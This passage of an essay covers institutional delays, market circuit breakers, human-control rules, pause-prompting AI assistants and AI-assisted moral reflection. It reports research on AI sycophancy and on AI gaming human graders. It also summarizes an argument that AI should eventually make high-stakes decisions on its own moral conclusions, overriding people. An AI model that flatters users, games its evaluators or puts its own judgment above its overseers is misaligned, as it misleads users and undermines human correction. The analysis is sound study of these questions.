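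| Britain's House of Lords | Members reject a bill or don't finish debating it | At least 13 months | The House of Commons, by passing the bill again |
| US stock-market circuit breakers | Trading stops when prices fall 7% or 13% | 15 minutes | No trader |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Scientists agreed to put off certain experiments | 7 months | Any laboratory willing to break ranks |
| British 14-day limit on embryo research | A criminal law | Since 1990 | Parliament |
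| Irish citizens' assembly on abortion | Citizens studied the question before politicians acted | 18 months, including the referendum campaign | The government, which could have ignored it |

### Voting twice

To change the constitution, Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must pass the same text before and after an election. According to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, the purpose is to leave time to reflect and think through the consequences. Under *The Instrument of Government* (2024), the main part of the constitution, a third of the members can also put the proposal to a referendum on election day, which can reject the proposal but can't adopt it.

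In 2026 Sweden used this procedure to make abortion a constitutional right. The Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026) records votes on 20 May and 11 November, so the procedure put an election between the votes but added less than six months. The same proposal made it possible to take citizenship away from some people with dual nationality. Because the second vote has to be on identical wording, the new parliament could accept or reject the text but couldn't improve it. Brandt (2026), in *The severe attacks on the Swedish constitution the last week*, complains that there was little public debate before the second votes because the media were busy with the parties' negotiations over who would govern. Brandt opposes some of the changes and doesn't measure the debate, but an election doesn't guarantee that voters will think about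 the constitution.

Britain's unelected House of Lords can delay most bills passed by the elected House of Commons. Before 1911 it could block them. Now the Commons can overrule it by passing the bill again in the next session of Parliament, which in practice means a delay of at least 13 months, according to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*. Apart from bills on tax and spending, only seven have become law this way, partly because the Lords see little point in defeating a bill they can't stop.

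A recent bill on assisted dying shows what can happen in the meantime. In 2025 the Commons voted by 314 to 291 to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales choose to end their lives. Opponents in the Lords then proposed more than 1,200 amendments and used up the time left to pass the bill (Hendrix, *U.K. Parliament rejects bill to allow assisted dying for the terminally ill*, 2026). When an almost identical bill came back to the Commons in September 2026, members rejected it by 286 to 270. Janet Daby, who had voted for the earlier bill, said that nightmares about death had prompted her to switch sides (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, 2026).

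Votes in favour fell by 44 and votes against by five, so the bill lost because its support shrank. The totals don't show how many supporters switched and how many stayed away. The Lords had done more to use up time than to examine the bill, but the delay still led to another vote, at which some members had second thoughts. Supporters can fairly reply that an unelected house shouldn't be able to force another vote, and that dying people suffer from the delay. The Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* proposes a better use of the time before the next attempt.

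Amending the US Constitution takes a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress and the agreement of three-quarters of the states. The states took an average of one year and eight months to ratify an amendment, excluding the slowest case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ratification of Amendments to the U.S. Constitution*. The fastest ratification took 100 days in 1971, for the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18. Frost's *State-by-state ratification of 26th Amendment 1971* attributes the speed to a recent Supreme Court ruling that Congress could set the voting age only for federal elections, which meant states would have had to run elections with two different voting ages.

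The amendment that took longest to ratify delays any pay rise for members of Congress until after an election. Congress proposed it in 1789, but too few states ratified it. In 1982 Gregory Watson, a student in Texas, wrote a paper about it and began lobbying state legislatures, which completed the ratification in 1992, according to the National Archives' *A Record-Setting Amendment*. For most of the 202 years between proposal and ratification, hardly anyone was deliberating about congressional pay.

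A demanding procedure doesn't always prevent mistakes, even when states do deliberate. They took 394 days to ratify Prohibition, the ban on alcohol, and 288 days to ratify its repeal in 1933, according to the National Archives' *Amending the Constitution*. Most Americans turned against the ban only after living under it.

### Evidence and new voices

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes, for example from tumour viruses, might escape and make people ill. Scientists had no legal duty to comply, but as far as anyone knows they all did. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that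 were stricter for riskier experiments.

Working groups used the seven months to assess the hazards of different experiments. At the meeting, the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, which gave researchers an option between going ahead and stopping. The US government later relaxed its rules as experience showed that most of the experiments were safer than scientists had feared.

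However, almost everyone with a vote at Asilomar was a scientist, and the organizers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took part in a similar decision in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The city council imposed its own pause and appointed a board of local people, none of them experts in the field. After months of hearings, the board reached much the same conclusion as the scientists and let the research go ahead with some extra precautions.

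The 14-day rule, by contrast, sets a point at which researchers must stop growing human embryos. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it in 1984, six years after the first birth from in vitro fertilization, and Parliament made it law in 1990. At about 14 days an embryo forms the primitive streak, the first sign of its body plan, and can no longer split into twins. The committee also wanted a number that everyone could check. For decades the rule barely constrained scientists, because they couldn't keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

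The limit began to hold research back only then, and people began to reconsider it. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took longer experiments off its list of forbidden work. It recommended public discussion first and a review of each proposal. Britain's fertility regulator recommended a 28-day limit in 2024. Critics say this shows that scientists keep a limit only until it gets in their way. Defenders answer that the limit worked, because it allowed useful research while giving the public time to get used to that research. Both could be right, since the public can get used to research without finding good reasons for it.

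Ireland gave members of the public a central role in reconsidering its abortion ban. Voters had added the near-total ban to the constitution in 1983, and politicians avoided the issue for years afterwards. From November 2016, a citizens' assembly of 99 people, chosen to resemble the population and chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the issue. They heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced a decision about abortion. In April 2017, 64% of the members voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then examined the assembly's recommendations, and in May 2018, 66% of voters agreed to lift the ban.

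The assembly may have changed politicians' minds more than the public's. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. If so, the assembly mainly gave politicians evidence that the public would accept a reform they had thought too risky. Assemblies aren't always such a good guide to referendum results. In 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that came out of another assembly's work, though the government had changed that assembly's wording.

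### The case against slow institutions

The more bodies that can block a decision, the harder it is to change anything, including an injustice. The US Senate is the classic example. Its rules let members block a bill by refusing to stop talking, a tactic called the filibuster. The House of Representatives passed a bill against lynching in 1922, and Southern senators filibustered it. The House passed similar bills in 1937 and 1940, which also failed in the Senate. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022. In 1964, opponents of the Civil Rights Act held it up for 60 working days before the Senate voted, for the first time, to end a filibuster of a civil rights bill.

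These senators had enough evidence. Black Americans had little say in how long the delay lasted, because Southern states largely kept them from voting. A rule that protects a minority of legislators can therefore hurt minority groups outside the legislature.

Defenders of slow procedures reply that they stop more bad laws than good ones. In 1788 James Madison argued that a senate could protect the people against "their own temporary errors and delusions". Suppose a good reform has an 80% chance of getting through any one body, and a bad reform has a 40% chance. If four bodies must agree, and each decides independently, the chances are

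good reform: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%,

bad reform: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 2.6%.

In this example, good reforms are twice as likely as bad ones to pass one body and 16 times as likely to pass four. But with four bodies, most good reforms fail. The calculation also assumes that the bodies make mistakes independently. If the members of all four share a prejudice, the added bodies screen out very little.

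A better reply may be that a body can have the power to delay without the power to block. The House of Lords has had roughly this power since 1911, and a Senate that could delay bills by only 13 months couldn't have permanently stopped the anti-lynching bill of 1922. Defenders also say that a long debate helps the losers accept defeat. Richard Russell, who led the filibuster against the Civil Rights Act of 1964, urged Southerners to obey it after it passed. That benefit matters, but it hardly justifies a century of lynchings without a federal law against them.

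Sweden will make its constitution harder to amend from April 2027, when the second vote on an amendment will need two-thirds of all members, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). The stated aim is to protect democracy and the rule of law. An article in The Conservative says the change will cement the constitution, and suggests that parties which win two elections in a row have arguably earned the right to amend it. *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026) reports that the change passed by 284 votes to 61, which would have been enough under the new two-thirds rule.

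People also bypass slow institutions. Congress has the power to declare war but last used it in 1942, and presidents have fought many wars since. Voluntary restraint is even weaker. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies before society broadly agreed to it. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. A court sent him to prison after the children had been born.

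Sweden has tried to control such shortcuts by writing one into the constitution. The Riksdag's *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap (vilande grundlagsförslag m.m.)* (2026) describes amendments that, from January 2027, let parliament give the government special powers in a serious peacetime crisis and withdraw them at any time. According to Teige's *Who Holds Power in a Swedish Crisis?* (2026), the government can also activate the powers itself when it clearly can't wait for parliament. Brandt adds that the government must submit any especially urgent rules to parliament within a week, and that these rules last at most three months. Ministers can therefore act in time, but must defend what they did soon afterwards.

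The objection that slow institutions can be bypassed is especially serious for AI. A slow legislature doesn't delay companies that can act without a new law. If an AI company can do something new in a week and lawmakers need two years to respond, more debate in parliament gives the public no extra time before the company acts.

### Pauses at machine speed

Stock exchanges face a similar problem, because computers can trade thousands of times before a committee can meet. American exchanges introduced automatic halts, called circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Traders can use the break to check the news, raise cash and decide whether they want to sell.

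Even a pause of a few seconds may help. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. At 2.45 pm the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in a leading futures contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The pause was too short for anyone to deliberate, but it interrupted the chain of reactions.

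Longer halts have had mixed results. One stopped trading at the opening on 16 March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, and the index still ended the day 12% down. Investors had good reason to be afraid, and a break couldn't change that. In January 2016 China introduced halts triggered by falls of 5% and 7%. Traders apparently rushed to sell before the second halt could stop them, and on 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

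### Rules that require a person to decide

Governments have begun to require human involvement in some decisions made with AI. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to make the decision when an insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. The European AI Act will require two people to confirm a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt some police and border work. The EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027. But in October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers.

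The most consequential promises concern war. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in December, was that the countries should keep AI "always under human control".

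Human involvement doesn't guarantee deliberation. An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds is involved, as were the testers who let through most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A president who learned of incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to decide, even if the law reserved the choice for a human. None of these promises of human involvement sets a minimum time for deciding, and in combat a fixed wait could get people killed. A government could more easily require time for decisions made before the fighting, such as what kinds of target an AI system may propose.

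### Pacing decisions made with AI

Suppose a bank's AI agents can change the terms of 1,000 loans an hour and its ethics committee needs three days to meet. By then the agents could have changed 72,000 loans. If the software stops them after 200, the committee can look at what happened to those borrowers before anyone decides about the rest. This circuit breaker lacks judgment, but it gives the committee time to meet and supply it. It only works if somebody has chosen the right thing to count, since an agent could delete a vital database without reaching a limit of 200 changes.

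For a single large decision, such as replacing a government office with AI, a second vote would be more useful. The plan could wait until a different group, ideally including some of the people it affects, had approved it. Requiring identical wording, as Sweden does, would stop an AI system from changing the plan after people had approved it. The second group should still be able to send a plan back with objections.

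When waiting is too dangerous, governments could follow Sweden's crisis rules, which let officials act but make the action expire unless others renew it. The deadlines would have to be shorter, though. If AI made events move ten times as fast, parliament would need to review the government's action within about 17 hours, a tenth of a week, to keep the same control. Expiry also can't reverse some harms, such as deaths or the publication of secrets.

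A company that adopts any of these delays alone may lose business to competitors that don't. American stock exchanges avoid this problem by halting trading at the same time, so traders gain nothing by moving to another exchange. Companies that use AI agents would probably need a similar common rule, and legislators would have to write it before the agents were in use.

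## Trials and designs of AI assistants that ask people to pause

Even without a new law, an AI assistant could help people slow down their own decisions by suggesting a delay. Suppose a landlord tells an assistant to send eviction notices to twelve tenants who are behind on their rent. The assistant could first point out that two of them had paid on time for nine years until last winter. It could ask what the landlord will think of the decision in a month, or offer to hold the notices until morning. If the landlord still wants to send them, the assistant does so, but it has restored a little of the friction that clerks and junior colleagues used to supply. Unlike a confirmation click, which checks that the user meant to give the order, these questions prompt the user to consider whether the order is a good one.

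### Coaches, advisers and Socratic questions

*Design Sketches* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes rough ideas for five such tools, which it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder". One, *reflection scaffolding*, is an AI coach that mostly listens, asks the occasional question and challenges things that seem wrong. It might help people separate what they want from what they think they should want. Another, the *guardian angel*, runs alongside email and other software and looks for signs that the user is tired, rushed or about to do something unkind. It might then show a faint cue, ask a question or give a full warning, with buttons to rewrite the message, postpone it or consult someone else.

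Forethought thinks people will tolerate guardian angels only if they are very reliable. Suppose someone sends 1,000 messages a month and would later regret five of them. Software that flags four of those five and 2% of the rest would give four useful warnings and about 20 false ones. Most users would soon ignore the warnings, as they do approval requests. An assistant that interrupted only for decisions such as evictions might do better, because these are easier to recognize than regrettable messages.

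Philosophers proposed moral assistants before chatbots became common. Giubilini and Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017) starts from the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Their adviser would have these qualities but would also take account of the user's own principles and values. Lara and Deckers's *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019) instead favours a system that questions users, as Socrates did, and leaves the conclusion to them. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) argues that AI must strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves if it is to improve them morally more than human teaching does.

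An adviser of the first kind might tell the landlord that evicting the two long-standing tenants is inconsistent with having been lenient with another late payer last year. This takes seconds and would catch double standards like Condorcet's. But if the landlord's principles are cruel, applying them consistently won't help. A Socratic assistant could ask why one bad winter should outweigh nine good years, and whether the landlord would accept that rule as a tenant. Such questions can lead people to revise their principles, but answering them takes time.

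According to an interview in Nautilus, nobody had developed the Socratic assistant commercially, though some companies had contacted Lara about it. Ordinary chatbots can now hold this kind of conversation with anyone who asks. Forethought worries that the people who would gain most from a coach, including important decision-makers in governments and AI companies, may be the least likely to want one.

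### Experiments that make people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept a machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some people saw its suggestions immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. The table shows how well people chose which ingredient to remove.

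| | No AI | AI advice at once | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People who had to stop and think were less likely to follow the AI on questions it got wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that having to stop and think made people slightly less accurate when it was right (roughly 67% correct, compared with 72% for AI users who didn't have to). Such pauses are therefore most useful when advice is often wrong or when its mistakes are serious, as they are with irreversible steps.

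None of the three methods clearly beat the others, so waiting may have worked about as well as choosing first. This result is encouraging for timed delays, but the participants had a factual puzzle to work on while they waited. Waiting did not make the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study more consistent.

Buçinca and colleagues say that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the average ratings show only a mild dislike. On a five-point scale, people rated their desire to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing versions more complex. The clearer result is that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, perhaps because they checked it less.

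The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who correctly chose both the removal and the replacement from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy hard thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review plans and drafts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written for five workplace writing tasks. The researchers had planted mistakes in three of the five tasks. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

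The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the what-if group most often, but no group differed significantly from the people who got no prompt. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions prompt appeared to cut the odds of a correct judgment by more than half. However, that analysis contradicts the raw results in two ways. It reverses the order of the four groups, and it makes the faulty drafts look easier to judge than the sound ones. Wrong answers may have been coded as right, in which case the analysis supports the assumptions prompt. The experiment is weak evidence either way until someone repeats it.

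People's preferences again didn't match the results. Those who got both the assumptions prompt and the what-if prompt rated them more helpful than the assumptions-only group rated theirs, but did no better than that group. In separate interviews, 12 people tried the assumptions prompt, the what-if prompt and no prompt. Six liked the assumptions prompt best, four preferred the what-if prompt and one preferred no prompt. While looking for assumptions, one interviewee realized that the AI's plan favoured one group's point of view, which the task hadn't called for.

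That was the closest either experiment came to a moral question, and no participant was making a decision with lasting effects on other people, so the experiments can't show that a landlord would reconsider. Still, the what-if prompt resembles asking what someone will think in a month, and its poor results are a reason not to rely on that question alone. Telling the landlord about the tenants' payment record seems more promising, since extra time has helped most in experiments that gave people something new to think about.

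### Sycophancy and the business of agreeing

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users, which is nearly the opposite of asking them to reconsider. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models. They tested the models with general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

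The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Stanford (2026) says this figure covers both the advice requests and the Reddit posts. It must mean percentage points, because people's endorsement rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. The researchers had chosen posts where readers condemned the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. On the general requests, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%. The models also endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts.

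These rates count only replies that clearly took a side, typically 885 of the 3,027 on general advice. The human replies came from popular Reddit comments and advice columnists, and may be blunter than a friend's. The tests ran from March to August 2025 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint), so current models may do better or worse.

The researchers then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table compares people who got support with people who got criticism.

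| Quarrel | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined, with the reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Willingness to make amends was measured by combining participants' ratings of how willing they were to apologize, do something to improve matters and change their own behaviour. Some participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Labelling a reply as coming from an AI made people trust it less but didn't weaken its effect.

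Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as morally unacceptable, although the quarrels were ambiguous, so some users may have ended up too willing to apologize. The experiments also measured intentions rather than what people later did. Designers could still use the finding that the supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, since an assistant could do both without taking sides.

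Users rated the replies that told them they were right 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more willing to use the model again. Developers train models partly on what users prefer, so training on these ratings can reinforce flattery.

An assistant that advises delay is at a further disadvantage because it leaves the job undone as well as withholding approval. The landlord could have a rival product send the notices a minute later. Ratings collected right after a reply would also record the landlord's irritation but not any gratitude a month later. Forethought suggests judging such tools by what users endorse after careful reflection, but that feedback arrives slowly. A company that earned a commission on purchases would have a more direct reason to avoid pauses, since it would lose money whenever a customer decided not to buy.

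Some commercial pressure works against assistants that simply agree with their users. In April 2025, after public complaints, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI said that people who tried the update beforehand had seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Organizations that bear the consequences of their own mistakes may also want a tool that questions them, and Forethought names finance, law and healthcare as possible first customers. In a related series of proposals, Forethought suggests tests for comparing how well models avoid sycophancy and manipulation. Cheng and colleagues doubt that markets will solve the problem of sycophancy and suggest that regulators could require audits for it before a model is released.

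### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says Claude should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". Claude should point out when a course of action seems mistaken but respect the decision of the person in charge. It should also take special care before destructive actions, when stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. Claude may refuse to help with something it judges seriously unethical, which goes beyond obedience as defined here.

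OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more weight to instructions. The model should obey users and the developers who build on it, except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. It should also control side effects and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. The February 2025 version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), says the assistant "may politely push back" when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. It advises the assistant to raise the concern briefly and then accept the user's decision. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI adds that it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

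Users can switch much of this off. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule against sycophancy at "user level", which means a user can override it. Pointing out possible conflicts between a request and the user's goals is only a "guideline", which is even easier to override. A landlord who doesn't want comments can simply say so. This respects the user's wishes, but it makes the pause least effective for people who are determined not to reconsider.

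Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 is mostly about human control. It ranks this above finishing a task and requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported that month. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Like other promises of human control, such rules don't ensure that the person in charge has thought about the order. It is also much easier to tell a model to check before deleting a database than to tell it which emails are morally serious.

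### Paternalism and manipulation

Many people will resent software that questions their judgment. In an online discussion, *Forethought on AI for wisdom*, one person called the idea "AI nag-ware" and said it was about the last thing they wanted installed, though they didn't rule out an experiment. Another objection is that a competent adult may have thought about a decision for months before typing an instruction, and the assistant has only the instruction to go on. Someone leaving a violent partner, for example, doesn't need a chatbot to suggest waiting a day.

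A pause can also steer people, because whoever designs the assistant chooses which decisions to interrupt and which facts to mention. An assistant that questioned every donation to one political party and none to the other would influence elections even if it never refused to make a donation. In live chats, Cheng and colleagues found that eight exchanges can shift how people judge their own conduct, in a direction set by a hidden instruction. Forethought calls tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices "fallen angels". Socratic questions can also steer people, because a questioner can lead someone to a conclusion while appearing to leave it to them.

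The usual reply is that users can set their own prompts in advance. In January the landlord could tell the assistant to hold any eviction notice for two days and show the tenant's payment history first. The pause in March would then follow the landlord's own instruction. Forethought similarly wants its coach to work toward objectives agreed with the user. This also makes manipulation easier to spot, because users can compare what the assistant does with what they asked for.

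If a landlord sets a prompt in advance and later changes their mind, it is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. If nothing can cancel the delay, the landlord may be unable to act when a tenant is threatening the neighbours. A cancellation could take effect only after a wait, like an increase in a spending cap, with an exception for emergencies, but angry people often believe they are facing one. Users can also plan only for the kinds of decision they foresee. Nobody would have asked in advance for a reminder about Wei Dai's creatures in the game. For unfamiliar questions, an assistant would need a more general instruction, such as to speak up when a request raises a moral issue the user hasn't faced before.

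Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, so the objection is much weaker when the decision would hurt someone else. The tenants have more at stake than the landlord, and a two-day wait to protect them isn't paternalistic towards anyone. But a pause meant to protect tenants shouldn't depend on the landlord choosing to set it up. A company's board could require one for its managers, and legislators could require one for everyone. In many places the law already makes landlords give notice or go to court before they evict anyone.

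## Proposals to speed up moral reflection with AI

AI might speed up moral reflection itself, whereas an assistant that asks people to pause slows the decision down. Suppose a country has to decide whether companies may delete AI systems that say they don't want to be deleted. An AI mediator could help citizens understand one another's objections and find what they agree on. An AI philosopher could work through the arguments and give parliament its conclusions to assess. Or parliament could let AI make the decision. Each option leaves people less to do than the one before, which saves time but makes mistakes harder to catch.

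### Helping people understand one another

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who thought that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in the journal *Science* in 2024. People in small groups in Britain each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model then drafted several statements of the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the program picked the one that would do best in a vote. The members criticized that statement, and the first model used their criticisms to revise it.

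More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and members' views tended to move closer together afterwards. This could save a lot of time in a citizens' assembly, since a program can quickly read thousands of opinions. But a statement that most of a group accepts may still be wrong. In the United States in 1925, such a machine might have found common ground on compulsory sterilization. It can also reconcile only the people who take part, which would leave out the AI systems facing deletion.

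AI can also argue with people one at a time. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They expect AI to be useful here partly because people arguing on social media quickly lose patience and AI doesn't. Conspiracy theories are an easy case, though, because the researchers knew which side was right.

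The obvious danger is that AI will be just as good at arguing for things that are wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that anyone could have the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers and lobbyists. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in 2025 with nearly 77,000 British adults that give some support to this worry. The techniques that made AI models more persuasive on political issues also tended to make their claims less accurate. People might respond by refusing to listen to any argument from an AI, including good ones.

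MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI can check arguments too, and could earn trust by being right about things people can verify. A checker could catch an invented statistic or a conclusion that doesn't follow. It would help much less with an argument that has correct facts and valid logic but starts from a bad moral premise.

### AI that does moral philosophy

MacAskill and Moorhouse call their more ambitious hope "augmented and automated wisdom". AI social scientists would predict the effects of policies, AI advisers would design more humane regulations, and AI might eventually reason better than people about ethics. They suggest that if an AI has a long record of accurate forecasts, people might come to trust it on questions whose answers nobody can check. But they also point out that officials can already consult impartial experts and still choose advisers largely for loyalty and shared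 ideology.

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, looks at how people might build an AI philosopher. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he estimates about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. He points out that humans acquired some philosophical insight even though evolution selected them for having children. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so once AI could do it well, progress might be quick.

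Dai has moved toward a similar view. In 2019, Dai told Rohin Shah that the lack of experiments would hold AI back in philosophy, because nothing would reveal its mistakes. In a more recent online discussion, Dai called it plausible that AI could speed up philosophy much more than science, because scientists have to wait for results. Both points can be true, since an AI philosopher might produce a century of arguments in a week and have no way to tell which were good. Owen Cotton-Barratt notes in a Forethought article on AI safety that the same difficulty also makes theoretical research hard to automate.

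Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways around this. In one, the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI models on the quality of their reasoning, whatever they conclude, and developers use the grades to improve the models. The improved models then grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can write, which seems true up to a point. Many readers who could never have written Derek Parfit's books on ethics can see that they are good.

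However, a process that runs through many generations needs many sound judgments. If each generation has a 90% chance of correctly recognizing what is better than itself, the chance that ten in a row do so is about 35% (0.9^10). Later generations might correct earlier mistakes, or they might inherit them as preferences. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for a Forethought podcast, doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

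The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to build several very capable AIs that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, for example, and another to simple theories. Developers would see which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then ask it about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog finds this the most promising plan but admits that methods that work on checkable questions may not work in ethics. An AI that strongly prefers simple theories might do best in physics but then arrive at a moral theory that leaves out much of what matters.

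Dai's objection to MacAskill applies to both plans. MacAskill had suggested preparing now so that AI could start on these problems months earlier, and making sure that the most important decision-makers listened to the results. Dai replied that this could backfire badly, because human judgment is the only known way to measure progress on such problems, and AI may find it easier to game that judgment than to make real progress. Dai noted that researchers who use language models to grade other models in training seem to run into a similar problem constantly. Dai also asked what would happen if leaders couldn't, or shouldn't, trust the results. In that case, getting them to listen would make matters worse.

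People may need to know what good philosophy is before they can check an AI's philosophy, but if they knew that, they would need the AI less. The best answer from Bentham's Bulldog is to try several methods and trust the conclusions on which they converge. Convergence would be evidence, but weaker evidence than it looks if all the AIs learned from the same books and the same philosophers graded them.

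Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, distinguishes between the ability to do philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection and the disposition to do it. An AI would need both. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks sufficiently advanced AI will probably have the ability, and worries more about the disposition. Such ability makes Dai's problem worse in one respect, because an AI that understood philosophy very well would also understand what its graders liked to read.

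### Handing over decisions

If AI became much better than people at ethics, it might seem odd for people to keep checking its moral judgments. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because developers could make it more virtuous than people, it could be far more intelligent, and it could decide fast enough to keep up with events. The AI would act on its own moral conclusions, including ones that people dislike, rather than simply obey.

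He doesn't want to do this yet. People would first need strong evidence that the AI had no hidden aims, and professional philosophers could help judge whether it was good at philosophy. The AI should have stable preferences but be willing to change them for good reasons, and it should be vastly more intelligent than humans. It should also have proved itself on smaller decisions, such as running a company, and then spent a period making big decisions together with people.

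The AI would follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise look for a compromise among the views people would hold after careful reflection. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a parliament of moral theories. If half of humanity would end up wanting the greatest total happiness, that view would get half the seats.

Bentham's Bulldog argues against the obvious alternative, which is to let AI advise and people decide. He compares it to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He adds that people would be most likely to reject the advice they most needed, because they have usually already corrected the moral errors they are willing to correct. He says few people would change much if AI told them that the suffering of wild animals was a huge moral problem. The students who took a class on the ethics of meat did buy somewhat less meat afterwards, but most carried on as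 before.

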